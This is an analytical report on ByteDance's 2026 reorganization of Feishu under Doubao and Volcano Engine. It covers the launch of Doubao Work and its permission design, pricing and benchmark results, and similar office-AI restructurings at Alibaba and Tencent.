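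ARR is more likely. Feishu normally describes its growth in ARR, and 中国企业家 describes 财经's figure for the second quarter of 2026 as ARR. Writers are also more likely to shorten "annual recurring revenue" to "revenue" than to do the reverse. But earlier ARR figures give some reason for doubt. According to 奇点湃, Feishu's ARR was $100 million in 2022 and over $200 million in 2023, with a target of more than $300 million for 2024. If ARR grew 60% to 3 billion yuan in 2025, it would have been about 1.9 billion yuan, or less than $280 million, in 2024. Feishu would then have missed its target, which is possible, but no one has reported it.

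The choice affects the estimate of how much Feishu took in. If ARR rose steadily from 1.9 billion to 3 billion yuan during 2025, revenue for the year was probably closer to 2.4 billion.

中国企业家 estimates Feishu's staff costs at 3.2 to 4 billion yuan a year, or 800,000 to 1 million yuan for each of its about 4,000 employees. Staff would therefore have cost more than Feishu's subscriptions were worth at the end of 2025, even before computing and marketing costs. 奇点湃 mentions higher estimates, including an annual loss of 2.5 billion yuan, but no official figures support them. Xie Xin said in September 2024 that losses were shrinking.

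The comparison with staff costs is a little unfair to Feishu because it compares 2025 income with mid-2026 staffing. If ARR was about 2.4 billion yuan in mid-2025, growth of over 100% would have raised it to nearly 5 billion a year later, more than the highest estimate of staff costs. Feishu may still have been losing money after its other costs, as 中国企业家 reports, but its finances were improving quickly when ByteDance broke it up.

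Feishu published its own account of this growth in September. 钛媒体's *当Agent进入组织 飞书重新设计了一遍协同办公* reports that ARR grew 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier. The figure compares growth rates, not ARR itself. If ARR had grown 100%, for example, the rate a year earlier would have been 40%.

Over 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products. This may be the most useful figure for Tan's salespeople, because it shows that companies choosing an office app were willing to buy AI at the same time. 黄青春 notes that all of Feishu's AI features run on Doubao models, so these purchases also increase use of the models. But the figure covers only new customers, and it doesn't show how much they spent on AI or whether they would have paid for it separately. A customer that added AI for a few employees would count the same as one that bought it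 for everyone.

ByteDance has not said whether Tan or Zhao Qi would be responsible for Feishu's losses after July 30, or whether Xie's plan to make a profit by 2030 still applied.

### Volcano Engine's share of the market

IDC put Volcano Engine's share of China's public-cloud MaaS market at 49.5% for 2025. An earlier IDC report, which Zhang (2025) cited that August, put it at 46.4%, more than Baidu's and Alibaba's clouds combined. So Volcano Engine was already well ahead, and its lead had grown only slightly.

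The figure covers models that customers in China reach over a shared cloud. It excludes Volcano Engine's overseas sales and models that companies run on their own computers. News accounts don't specify whether IDC measured tokens or money. If it measured money, and Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue was about 1.5 billion yuan, the whole market was worth only about 3 billion yuan in 2025, roughly the value of Feishu's subscriptions.

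On these figures, Feishu was a bigger business than Volcano Engine's MaaS in 2025. By July 2026, ByteDance's model business was running at more than five times Feishu's probable ARR, although the model business's total may include internal use and overseas sales. This reversal helps explain why ByteDance put Feishu's salespeople under Tan, even though they may have been the better sales force.

Volcano Engine remained far behind Alibaba in cloud services as a whole, but Tan had stopped trying to catch up there. He told Cheng that two years earlier he had wanted a larger share of the cloud market, but that his goal was now AI cloud services. He expected traditional cloud computing to stay at perhaps $100 billion a year while the AI-driven market reached $1 trillion.

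## What ByteDance said it wanted, and other explanations

ByteDance explained the breakup of Feishu gradually. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, set out the company's priorities in June 2026, the company published a few sentences of aims on July 30, and Liang gave his fullest argument almost seven weeks later. These statements are consistent, but only the last explains in any detail why an office app, an AI assistant and a cloud business belong together.

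### June and July: general aims

In his June 23 speech to Volcano Engine's FORCE conference, Liang called climbing the AI peak ByteDance's most important task and argued that a climb takes concentration. The technology news site 快科技 quotes him promising "long-term and firm" investment in selling model access (MaaS). *梁汝波：字节跳动2026年将“攀登AI高峰* (王, 2026) reports that he also said AI was still at an early stage and that the industry should return to fundamentals and real uses.

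The speech helps explain why Volcano Engine gained from the reorganization. It explains much less about Feishu because, as 彦飞 points out, Liang did not mention office AI. Liang's January remarks are more relevant to Feishu, since he said the Doubao and Dola assistants should bring ByteDance's existing products together.

On July 30, ByteDance said it wanted Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine to coordinate more closely on workplace products and services. The Next Web quotes a second aim, "stronger AI product competitiveness and customer service capabilities". The two parts of that phrase match the two new organizations, with Zhao Qi responsible for products and Tan Dai for customers. But these aims could apply to almost any merger. ByteDance set no public targets and did not say what had been going wrong.

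The company did explain the name of Tan's organization, the Creativity Service Platform. It refers to ByteDance's mission, "inspire creativity, enrich life", and to Liang's account in his June letter of how computation serves that mission. On this reading, Tan's staff sell computation that customers use for creative work. The name also lets ByteDance avoid choosing between Feishu and Volcano Engine, though new customers would have trouble telling from it what the unit sells.

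ByteDance also promised that Feishu's existing products and services would stay the same, which mattered to companies that keep years of documents and messages in Feishu. The published wording gives no end date, does not mention prices or future features, and leaves room for additions. The business magazine 财经天下 reported that many users found a new Doubao tab at the bottom of their Feishu app after the announcement, because ByteDance was testing a business edition of Doubao with some Feishu customers. In late August the company told Caixin that it would preserve existing users' "rights and services" (*ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao*, 2026). That wording leaves out products, but a translated phrase is too little evidence of a change in policy.

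### August: business customers and revenue

Liang first explained the merger himself at the all-hands meeting on August 6. 第一财经 reports that he gave three reasons: AI had advanced faster than expected in productivity work, business customers had become more important, and over 90% of Feishu's new customers were also buying its AI products. He described the merger as preparation for building good office products and serving businesses better.

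This account explains the timing of the reorganization, which the July statement did not. It also treats Feishu's success as a reason to break Feishu up. That could make sense, because strong sales of AI features to office customers suggest a market that a larger organization could pursue. But those sales also show that Feishu was already selling AI well on its own.

Liang presented the merger as part of a strategy he called the "thick trunk", in which ByteDance would concentrate on a few large, closely related businesses that could support smaller ones, as Douyin supports online shopping and local services. He hoped Doubao would become another such trunk. According to 黄青春, Liang clarified that narrowing the company's range meant only gathering resources around these few businesses, not closing others. Under this strategy, Feishu is one of the businesses that Doubao supports.

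At the same meeting, Liang acknowledged that the leading language models from abroad had pulled further ahead of ByteDance's. The company would keep developing its own and accept being behind for a time, according to the newspaper 每日经济新闻. Liang did not connect this to the merger, but the gap gives ByteDance a reason to compete on more than the quality of its models. A business customer might choose a somewhat weaker model if that model already works with the customer's files and permissions.

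A speaker at the meeting also said of large models that the market's potential was large enough that ByteDance did not worry about the economic return, but that "revenue still matters". 字母榜 attributes this remark to Zhao, while a report that 凤凰网科技 published on the day of the meeting attributes it only to ByteDance. Zhao probably did say it, as he was one of the executives present, but the attribution depends on one article.

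黄青春 goes further, writing that model access, Doubao subscriptions and sales to companies must all eventually bring in more cash than they use, though this seems to be his own interpretation. Zhao's remark was about large models in general, so it shows that he cared about revenue but not that revenue was the reason for the merger.

### September: Liang's case for integration

Liang made the technical case on September 15, at Feishu's annual conference. He said that AI agents had become good enough to use in late 2025, according to 董静. An agent has to work with people, their work environment and other agents, and the quality of its model limits what it can do. Liang concluded that agents, models and collaboration software must be closely integrated, as Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026) reports.

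He then gave each business a role. Doubao would supply employees with a general-purpose agent, and Feishu would hold the company's information and tools. Volcano Engine would supply models, computing power and development tools to companies that wanted to build their own agents. Those agents could also work inside Feishu. Liang promised to put more resources into the business market.

Liang also cited Microsoft, whose office software had prospered through several changes in technology, from Office to Office 365 to Teams. He thought this software had an even more secure market position than Windows. The example is a good reason for ByteDance to keep investing in Feishu, but a weak reason to put Feishu under the head of an AI assistant, since an office product can last for decades under its own management.

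Liang's speech also cannot fully explain the merger. ByteDance gave Feishu's product manager a secondary reporting line to Zhao in September 2025, before the date Liang gave for agents becoming usable. But 钛媒体 had published a very similar argument on the morning of the breakup, so Liang did not invent his for the conference.

### One sales report, five parts

钛媒体 argues that an agent needs at least five things to do real work in a company: a model, computing power, data, tools and an entry point where employees give it instructions. Office software and cloud computing used to be separate purchases, but an agent uses both in the same task.

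Suppose the manager of a company's eastern sales region asks an agent for a report on the third quarter. The order figures are in a database, but the reasons behind them are in Feishu chats, where a salesperson has written that a large customer postponed an order until October. The manager wants the same layout as last quarter's report, which is a Feishu document. The manager is allowed to see the eastern region's figures, but not other regions' figures or colleagues' commissions.

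The agent must first find out who is asking and what that person is allowed to open. It then queries the database, searches the chats and compares the results. If the database still counts the postponed order in September, the agent should notice the conflict and either ask about it or add a note. Finally, it writes the report as a Feishu document and shares it.

| What the agent needs | Its use in this task | Who owned it before July 30 | Change on July 30 |
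|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Plans the steps and writes the text | Seed built it; Volcano Engine sold access | None |
| Computing power | Runs the model and the agent | Volcano Engine | None |
| Data | Order database; chats and the old report | Volcano Engine's data platform, if the customer used it; Feishu | Feishu's part moved to Zhao's product team |
| Tools | Search chats, create and share a document | Feishu | Moved to Zhao's product team |
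| Entry point | The manager types the request | Feishu or the Doubao app | Both under Zhao |
| Permissions | Limit what the agent reads and who sees the result | Feishu for its own files; the database had separate controls | Feishu's part moved to Zhao's product team |

Although 钛媒体 lists permissions among the things Feishu contributes and not as one of its five parts, they may be the hardest part of this task. If the agent works through an account that can open everything, it could include another region's figures without the manager realizing. Giving the agent only the manager's own permissions prevents this, but the manager may still share the finished report with a salesperson who isn't allowed to see some of its numbers. The system therefore has to check permissions both when the agent reads the sources and when it shares its work.

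Errors are also more likely in long tasks. If a report takes six steps and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only about 74% of the time. To improve that rate, engineers have to find out which step failed, and before July 30 any of several teams could have been responsible for that step.

### Whether agents required a merger

The reorganization brought the tools, both entry points and Feishu's data and permissions under Zhao. It left the models with Seed and the computing power with Volcano Engine. If a good agent required one team to own all five parts, ByteDance would have needed a much larger merger. Tan's platform could offer customers all five together, which would help sell agents but wouldn't make them work better.

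There is also good evidence that separate teams can connect these parts through interfaces, which are agreed ways for one program to use another. Caixin Global reported in March that OpenClaw, which came from outside ByteDance, worked with Feishu. Companies can also buy office software from one AI developer and make their own models. DeepSeek makes its own, and 凤凰网科技 lists it among Feishu's customers.

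The strongest evidence comes from ByteDance itself, which on July 30 was already testing the business edition of Doubao with Feishu customers. The product could work with Feishu's documents, tables, meetings and group chats, and it included permission controls, data separation between companies, and security audits, according to 每日经济新闻. Feishu's product team had worked closely on its development. The Feishu and Doubao teams had therefore built much of what Liang later described while they still belonged to separate businesses.

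A merger does more than an interface between products to change what each team wants to build. As a separate business, Feishu had a reason to save its best features for its own AI products instead of giving Doubao equally good access. An interface also can't determine which team gets credit when a customer pays for a joint product.

ByteDance also kept expanding Feishu's interfaces after the merger. By September, Feishu had opened 767 functions to agents through a command-line interface, which lets a program control Feishu by sending it text commands. So the company evidently saw interfaces as necessary even with a combined team. Liang's technical argument strongly supports close cooperation, but the case for merging the teams depends mostly on whether ByteDance's managers could have cooperated without a merger.

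Liang's general preference for organizing by function may also have contributed. 每日经济新闻 reports that he wrote in his December letter that running some businesses as self-contained units was a compromise. Separating Feishu's product staff from its salespeople fits that preference, whether or not agents required it.

### Feishu's losses, or Doubao's

Outside writers have offered several less flattering explanations. One is that ByteDance was tired of paying for Feishu. Liang complained about poor returns in 2023, and outside estimates of Feishu's costs suggest it was still losing money in 2026. But ByteDance kept Feishu independent through two rounds of job cuts, then broke it up when its sales were growing faster than ever.

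In August, 黄青春 described Feishu's growth as slowing and its strategic value as declining. The company's figures contradict the claim about growth. Its annual recurring revenue grew at a record rate in the first half of 2026, and 董静 reports that it had 70% more small and medium-sized customers than a year earlier. Feishu chose these figures for its own conference, but nobody has published figures showing a slowdown. ByteDance has never said that Feishu's losses were a reason for the change.

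Doubao's losses are a better explanation. 彦飞 argues that chatbots are hard to make money from, and that agents make this worse because they can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens without raising income. Features from Feishu would give Doubao more to sell, especially to companies. 财经天下 makes a similar argument and contrasts Doubao's small daily income with its computing costs.

Other Chinese technology companies faced the same problem. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*, they turned to office products for steadier income after expensive consumer campaigns brought only short-lived gains in traffic. The article also warns that this income may not come, because Chinese companies are less used to paying for subscription software.

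ByteDance has confirmed part of this explanation. Liang said that business customers had become more important, and the remark attributed to Zhao shows that revenue mattered to the company. Neither said publicly that Doubao's costs had prompted the merger.

### Duplicated products and separate sales teams

There is strong evidence that Doubao, Feishu's Aily and TRAE Work overlapped, because anyone could see the products. 彦飞 adds that none of them covered a whole job. Doubao suited light work by one person and had no tools for teams, while Feishu relied heavily on the cloud and kept users inside its own system. Employees had to install several apps whose accounts and data did not connect. This complaint was partly out of date, since the same article says Doubao and Feishu had linked their accounts a month earlier.

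ByteDance came closest to confirming this explanation in its August statement to Caixin about coordinating resources better. A company has little need to do that if its teams never overlap, though ByteDance did not admit to wasting any resources. It also moved the TRAE and Coze teams closer to Doubao that month, which suggests it wanted fewer separate AI products and that Feishu was one case among several.

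The evidence about sales teams is also fairly good, though it is more about structure than results. Feishu and Volcano Engine each had their own salespeople and performance targets, according to 财经天下, and 黄青春 writes that they also had separate marketing and delivery systems for many of the same customers.

Doubao gave ByteDance another reason to combine the teams. 彦飞 notes that Doubao had done almost no selling to companies. A business edition of Doubao would need salespeople, and a third sales team would have made the overlap worse. ByteDance said on July 30 that the new platform would combine its ability to serve business customers, which confirms that it wanted a single sales organization. It has not said that the old teams competed.

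### Pressure from rivals

Tencent and Alibaba were pushing their own office agents in the summer of 2026. According to 黄青春, Tencent's WorkBuddy had nearly 21 million visits in June, more than ByteDance's TRAE coding tool and Alibaba's QoderWork combined. He argues that customers were starting to choose office software more for its agents than for its chat and documents, which would have weakened Feishu's main advantage. The visit figure covers desktop products and doesn't show how many companies paid for WorkBuddy or left Feishu.

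The timing makes pressure from rivals plausible, but it would also fit if all three companies had noticed the same improvement in agents. On the day of the breakup, 开柒 said no one outside the company knew whether Tencent and Alibaba had prompted it.

彦飞 took nearly the opposite view that day. He wrote that Alibaba and Tencent had made office AI a top priority for their leaders, while Liang and ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had said nothing publicly about the merger. He concluded that ByteDance probably saw office AI as an extra service and had little desire to compete with its rivals over it. That was a reasonable guess on July 30, but it became less convincing after Liang explained the merger to the whole company a week later and appeared on stage in September to promise more investment. 黄青春 compares that appearance to how Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, had promoted WorkBuddy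 on earnings calls.

ByteDance has not confirmed that its rivals influenced the decision. Liang rejected talk of "external pressure" on August 6, but he was talking about why ByteDance develops its own language models, not about the merger. In 第一财经's and Yicai Global's accounts of his August and September remarks, he justifies the merger by the size of the opportunity and does not mention Tencent or Alibaba.

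## Doubao Enterprise Edition and Doubao Work

ByteDance started putting Doubao into Feishu before it merged the two product teams on July 30, 2026. On August 25, less than four weeks after the merger, it launched Doubao Work, an office agent that can read a company's Feishu data and use it to carry out tasks. Many of the product's parts are older than the merged team.

### Links made before the merger

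The account link came first, around the end of June. Its reported effect was on contacts, not on company files.

Feishu's question-answering feature then switched to Doubao in mid-July. 中国企业家 describes the switch as automatic, so employees who opened the old feature found a different assistant. The change may have been smaller than it looked, because Feishu's AI features already ran on Doubao models.

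Doubao Enterprise Edition was a much bigger project. The same magazine dates its release to late June, although ByteDance was still testing it a month later. 开柒 reports that it ran inside Feishu and worked with customers' files, meetings and chats without extra setup. For example, an employee could ask what a meeting had decided or have the assistant draft a document based on an earlier one.

It could also answer questions from a company's own files. A language model's training doesn't cover a particular company's travel rules, so a product of this kind usually searches the files first and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The answer depends heavily on what the search finds. If it finds last year's travel policy, the model may present the old spending limit as current.

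郑施婧 makes a similar point about office assistants in *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”，是新插件还是新同事？* (2026), a column carried by DoNews. An assistant given a single document can read it but can't tell whether a newer version has replaced it. Feishu records who created a file, when, and for which project, which should help an assistant choose the right version. ByteDance's descriptions of the Enterprise Edition don't include an error rate, so it is hard to judge how much this helped.

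According to 潮涌AI, building the assistant into Feishu let employees use AI without changing how they worked, but they had to open Feishu first, while the agents from Tencent and Alibaba started from the desktop and worked across other programs. ByteDance removed that drawback in August by giving Doubao Work its own desktop app.

### Why permissions matter

The Enterprise Edition keeps each company's data separate from other customers' data. It uses permissions to limit what each employee can access through the assistant, and it records activity in audit logs that administrators can review.

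Permissions become more important when an assistant can search everything a company stores. Suppose someone in finance saves a list of salaries and mistakenly gives the whole company access. This may do no harm for years because nobody else knows the file exists. But if an employee asks the assistant what a typical engineer earns, the answer could come from that list. The assistant would then have exposed salary information even though it followed the company's permissions correctly.

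郑施婧 writes that poor permission management would be disastrous in a product with this much access. ByteDance addresses this by having the agent inherit the user's Feishu permissions, so it can see and do only what the user already can. This protects files that a company has restricted properly, but it doesn't correct wrong settings. A company with years of loosely shared documents would be wise to review them before turning the agent on.

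### What Doubao Work does

Doubao Work is both a product and a brand. It is available in Feishu, in the Doubao app and as a separate desktop program. A user describes a goal, and its agent divides the goal into steps, chooses tools and produces a result such as a report, a spreadsheet, a set of slides, a web page or a small application. According to 财经网's *字节跳动发布豆包工作，与飞书深度打通* (2026), users can select one part of a finished document and have the agent change only that part.

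With the user's permission, Doubao Work can also operate a web browser and other programs on the user's computer, for instance to fill in a form or process data in specialist software. It can continue a long task on a cloud computer after the user's machine is off, and the user can control the desktop remotely from a phone. For bigger jobs, several specialized agents can work together, such as one each for data, research and design.

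郑施婧 reports that when Doubao Work controls a Windows computer, it runs in a sandbox, an environment separate from the user's own desktop. The user can keep working, watch what the agent is doing, and pause it, take over or go back a step. The sandbox limits damage to the computer, but it would not by itself stop the agent from sending a colleague the wrong figures through Feishu.

Doubao's paid version already had much of this. Jiemian's *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities* lists control of a user's computer, web browsing, add-on skills and scheduled tasks among the features ByteDance released on June 24. 中国企业家 also lists office documents, images, video and websites. In *实测豆包工作* (2026), a hands-on test published on launch day, the technology site 爱范儿 describes Doubao Work as Doubao's existing work mode turned into a separate product.

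A combined team would have made the most difference to the Feishu connection, but the Enterprise Edition had already provided much of that too. Wang Peng (王鹏), a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, seems to divide the credit fairly. He told 北京商报 in *“豆包工作”上场* (2026) that ByteDance had built up the necessary capabilities beforehand, and he expected the merger to speed up decisions and make the teams work together more efficiently.

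### How it connects to Feishu, and which tools it absorbed

Doubao Work does not require Feishu, but logging in with a Feishu company account gives it access to the chats, documents, meeting notes and calendar that the account can open. 钛媒体 reports that the product keeps personal and company data separate and that its output can go back into Feishu for colleagues to reuse. This partly settles who owns the work an employee does with Doubao, since files made under a company login belong with the company's other files. The launch announcement doesn't explain what happens to an employee's conversations with the agent when the employee leaves.

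Doubao Work replaced the Enterprise Edition inside Feishu about two months after the Enterprise Edition first appeared. The entry that had opened the Enterprise Edition now opened Doubao Work.

ByteDance also decided to combine Doubao's work features with those of two other products, TRAE Work and Coze. The magazine 财经 gives their history in *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026). TRAE began in 2025 as a coding tool for programmers and later grew into an AI workspace for other office workers. Coze started inside ByteDance in 2023 as a way to build chatbots without writing code and by 2026 had become a platform where teams work with AI. TRAE's tools for programmers were to continue as a separate line under the Doubao brand.

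"Absorbed" is slightly too strong for launch day, because ByteDance had announced that it would combine the products but had not published a date for closing TRAE Work or Coze. It said that existing users' rights would not be affected. English-language coverage, including Caixin's, applies this assurance to the launch as a whole, while 财经 and 北京商报 present it as ByteDance's reply to questions about the TRAE and Coze teams. The assurance is better read as a promise to users of those products than as a new promise to Feishu's customers.

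### What it costs

People who downloaded the desktop program received 30 days free, and existing Doubao subscribers had their paid subscriptions extended by 30 days. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work*, which draws on Bloomberg's report, states that ByteDance had not announced prices for after the free period. Individuals would probably pay the existing Doubao subscription prices, since 爱范儿 tested the product on the middle plan, at 200 yuan a month, and existing subscribers received the extension. It is much less clear what a company would pay for a thousand employees.

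Doubao Work's plans give each user one allowance for using the agent over five hours and another for the week, rather than a fixed stock of credits. Both allowances refill automatically. This suits someone who works steadily, but a person who needs twenty reports in one afternoon could reach the limit and have to wait.

Companies worry instead that thousands of employees may use AI heavily without anyone knowing whether it is worth the money. 郑施婧 quotes a deliberately large example from Zhang Qingyuan (章庆元), chief executive of the office software company Kingsoft Office. If 100,000 employees each used $1,000 worth of tokens a month, the monthly bill would be $100 million, and their chief executive would want to know what the company had received for it.

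### One task from start to finish

爱范儿 had early access to Doubao Work and used it for the site's ordinary office work. One task was to prepare an event:

1. The tester supplied a brief for the event, the list of people who had signed up and price quotes from suppliers.
2. The tester asked for three editable files: a Word plan for running the event, an Excel analysis of sign-ups and budget, and PowerPoint slides for an internal proposal.
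3. Doubao Work produced all three and added speaker's notes to the slides.
4. Because the tester had logged in through Feishu, the files became Feishu cloud documents. The tester could choose who was allowed to open them and invite colleagues to edit them without leaving Doubao Work.

The whole job used 1% of the tester's five-hour allowance. At that rate the middle plan would cover roughly 100 such jobs in five hours, although the weekly limit might stop a user sooner. 爱范儿 found the results of its common office tasks good enough to use directly. It doesn't describe checking the budget against the suppliers' quotes. A mistake there would do the most harm, because a wrong total in the spreadsheet could easily reappear in the slides.

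Another task on the site depended much more on Feishu. A writer asked Doubao Work to make a portfolio from articles stored in Feishu. It chose the articles, worked out how to present the writer and built a web page. The links on the page kept their original access settings, so the agent did not open private drafts to new readers. The writer then asked it to send the page to a manager for review. Doubao Work found the manager in the company's staff records, wrote the message and sent it, labeled as coming from Doubao.

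The label is a sensible precaution, because without it the manager could reasonably assume the writer had composed the message. The task is also decent evidence that permission inheritance works in an ordinary case. Asking for a file the writer was not allowed to open would have been a harder test, but none of the published tasks does this.

### Independent evidence and criticism

爱范儿's test is useful but limited, because a single outlet with early access chose the tasks. 钛媒体 reports that Doubao Work had passed two certifications, one for its ability as an office agent and one involving a cloud benchmark, but does not name who awarded them.

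郑施婧 cites a more demanding test, SaaS-Bench, which gave AI models 106 tasks that required several business programs. Doubao 2.1 Pro, one of the models behind Doubao Work, fully completed about two of them (1.9%). The best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, completed about four (3.8%). Claude passed 43.9% of the individual checks within the tasks, so the low completion rates came largely from long tasks failing at some step.

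These results are a good reason to be careful with claims that an agent can take over an entire business process, especially one that runs outside Feishu. They don't measure how often Doubao Work fails, because the benchmark tested models rather than ByteDance's finished product, and newer models have appeared since. An agent in Feishu can also often call a function directly where it would otherwise have to navigate an unfamiliar program.

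The same column criticizes Doubao Work's dependence on ByteDance. The product offers only Doubao models, while Tencent's WorkBuddy lets users choose among several companies' models. A new team with few documents or past meetings in Feishu gains little from the product's connection to it, and Doubao Work may be no better than other agents at researching competitors' websites or industry reports. A company that puts most of its work into Feishu would find it hard to leave later.

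Doubao Work becomes more useful as a company stores more in Feishu, but that also makes switching harder. Customers who already rely on Feishu have accepted much of this risk, so it matters most to companies still choosing an office app. Many of them may not want to pay for one at all. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the AI company AInnovation, told Yicai Global that companies buy technology mainly to cut costs and work more efficiently, not to experiment.

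### Feishu 8.0 and Doubao Work Partner

Feishu released version 8.0 at its conference on September 15, where Liang Rubo promised more investment in business products. 财经网's *与豆包工作原生融合，飞书发布 8.0 版* (2026) describes it as a systematic rebuild of the app for agents. Employees can add an agent to a group chat by searching for its name, and several agents can work together in one group. Agents can write documents, change tables, arrange meetings and start approval requests. Xie Xin, whom the press still called Feishu's chief executive, presented the new version.

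The release also gave administrators more control over problems like Zhang Qingyuan's. They can see how employees use agents, limit AI use and restrict the most expensive models.

Outside agents can also work in Feishu, but Doubao Work is more closely connected to it. 财新网's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026) reports that Feishu and Doubao Work share one account system and that Doubao Work can draw on fuller context. Conversations and finished work now appear in both products, according to 智东西's *飞书8.0全面拥抱Agent，豆包工作伙伴发布，字节持续猛攻企业Agent* (2026). Feishu also added AI features to its tables and project software and introduced new earphones for meetings.

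The most unusual release was Doubao Work Partner, an agent that serves a whole team. It joins group chats under its own name, remembers discussions and documents, and can follow up on work without being asked. *飞书与豆包工作首次协同亮相，字节加码AI办公* (界面新闻, 2026) attributes this separate identity to Doubao Work in general, while 财经网 and 智东西 attribute it specifically to Partner. The difference matters because ByteDance was still developing Partner with selected companies and had not opened it to everyone.

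| | Doubao Enterprise Edition | Doubao Work | Doubao Work Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First available | Late June 2026 | August 25 | September 15 |
| Who could use it | Some Feishu customers, in testing | The public | Selected companies |
| Where it runs | Feishu | Feishu, the Doubao app and its own desktop app | Feishu, including group chats |
| Whose permissions apply | The company's access controls | The user's own | Its own, set by the company |

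Partner makes permissions more complicated. An agent that works for one person can inherit that person's access, but the members of a group often have different access. If Partner is allowed to read a contract and only half the group is, it must not quote the contract in the group. If it belongs to two groups, it could also reveal to one what it remembers from the other. Companies can set Partner's permissions, but the September announcement doesn't explain how Partner handles these cases.

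### Customers and sales

Feishu used the conference to show how many well-known companies it serves. *飞书 CEO 谢欣：飞书与豆包工作是 AI 时代的最优解* (吴, 2026) reports that Feishu's customers include nine of the ten most valuable listed Chinese carmakers, all of China's listed tea-drink groups, and nine of the ten companies that sold the most humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. Luckin, Starbucks and the convenience chain FamilyMart became customers during the year.

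These figures show that many leading companies use Feishu, but not how widely they use it. The carmaker figure includes companies that use Feishu only in part, so a carmaker might be counted even if only one department uses it. 界面新闻 warns that such numbers are not the same as market share.

The record sales growth that Feishu reported at the conference covered January to June, before the reorganization, so it can't show whether the change helped. Xie also said that Feishu's command-line project had almost six times as many stars as its rivals on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *梁汝波现身！飞书8.0正式发布，上半年ARR增长为去年同期2.5倍* (李, 2026). Stars show that developers are interested, but developers can star a project without using it.

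Neither the August nor the September announcement includes figures for Doubao Work's users, paying customers or sales. The complaints reported in the press came before its launch, so they are little evidence of how Feishu's business customers found it. 中国企业家 mentions that many users objected when Doubao introduced paid plans in June. In July, people online mocked "Doubao Office", the name they expected for the new product, as childish, according to 潮涌AI.

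### Whether Feishu stayed the same

ByteDance promised in July to keep Feishu's products and services the same, but the promise allowed for additions. The August update added a Doubao Work button to the bottom of the Feishu app, and three weeks later ByteDance released a version of Feishu redesigned for agents.

Feishu's chat, documents, meetings and tables continued, and the reported changes added to them, so the promise held in that sense. But it did not hold for a customer who took it to mean that the app would stay the same. The clearest replacement of an existing feature came two weeks before the promise, when Feishu's question-answering switched to Doubao.

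The effect on Lark's customers outside China is much less certain. The Chinese announcements describe Feishu and don't mention a version for Lark. Doubao is ByteDance's assistant for China and Dola is its counterpart elsewhere, so Doubao Work's launch in Feishu is not evidence that overseas customers received the same product. Yicai Global's English reports, including its account of Liang's September speech, call the product Lark throughout, which could easily lead readers to conclude that Doubao Work had launched in Lark abroad.

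## Similar reorganizations at Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba and Tencent also consolidated their office agents in July 2026. Alibaba put three overlapping products under the head of DingTalk, its workplace app, and Tencent moved part of one agent's team into another's department. ByteDance split Feishu between two organizations, but neither Alibaba nor Tencent split its workplace app. Alibaba had made a similar change in 2020, when it joined DingTalk to its cloud business.

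### Alibaba's first attempt, in 2020

On September 17, 2020, Zhang Jianfeng, then head of Alibaba's cloud business, announced a plan called 云钉一体, or cloud–DingTalk integration. According to 环球网's *阿里云进入2.0时代* (2020), he compared the existing cloud to a computer running DOS, which people control by typing commands, and the new one to Windows. Companies would build their own applications by clicking in a graphical interface instead of writing code. The cloud would run these applications, and DingTalk would supply the staff lists and the place where employees opened them.

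Alibaba reorganized within two weeks. Fu (2020) reports in *DingTalk Becomes Separate Business Unit of Alibaba Cloud* that Alibaba combined DingTalk's team with others, including the video cloud team, in a new "Big DingTalk" unit, and that DingTalk's founder, Chen Hang, left his post. According to EqualOcean, Alibaba made the change to give both DingTalk and the cloud business scale and profitability.

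Some people in the industry later called the plan premature. 钛媒体 explains that companies in 2020 mainly wanted to move their systems to the cloud. DingTalk and Alibaba Cloud could send each other customers, but a customer could use either one without the other.

DingTalk won large customers in this period. *Alibaba’s DingTalk Doubled Large Corporate Users After Strategy Pivot*, published by Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, reports that the number of customers with more than 100,000 people doubled to 600 in two years, after DingTalk turned toward large organizations in 2020. That is decent evidence that the sales strategy worked, but it doesn't show how many of these customers bought more cloud services because they used DingTalk, which was the goal of the integration.

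By late 2023 Alibaba was loosening the connection. In November, its chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), named DingTalk one of four strategic businesses. In a Peking University teaching case on DingTalk, 任润, 王辉, 金孟子 and colleagues (2025) take this to mean that Alibaba supported running DingTalk as an independent subsidiary.

### Alibaba's 2026 reorganization

Alibaba made DingTalk more central to the company again on March 16, 2026, when it formed a business group called Alibaba Token Hub (ATH). The group combined Tongyi Laboratory, which develops Alibaba's models, with the business that sells access to them, the Qwen assistant, a workplace unit called Wukong and a unit for new AI products. DingTalk became part of Wukong, according to Cheng's *Alibaba’s Wukong recasts DingTalk as part of AI-native work platform*. Wu, Alibaba's CEO, said "I will lead ATH directly", according to Reuters'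 *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). Qwen, DingTalk and model sales therefore had the same boss more than four months before ByteDance broke up Feishu.

The next day Alibaba launched an agent also called Wukong. It was a standalone app that Alibaba also planned to build into DingTalk (Sun, 2026, *Alibaba DingTalk CEO*). Alibaba already had two other agents for similar work. QoderWork, from the team behind the coding tool Qoder, was strongest at handling files on a user's computer. MuleRun, an internal start-up at Alibaba Cloud, specialized in long tasks in the cloud. Wukong's advantage was its access to DingTalk's approvals, calendars and documents.

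On June 11, Chen Yusen, who had been running MuleRun, replaced Chen Hang as head of DingTalk. Chen Hang had returned to the job only in April 2025. *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (The Business Times, 2026) connects his departure with an argument over AI. *WorkBuddy 跑出来后，钉钉飞书放下了“入口”执念* (新立场, 2026) adds that a former employee had posted a long criticism of a DingTalk AI project called ONE on Alibaba's internal network. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove that the post led to his departure.

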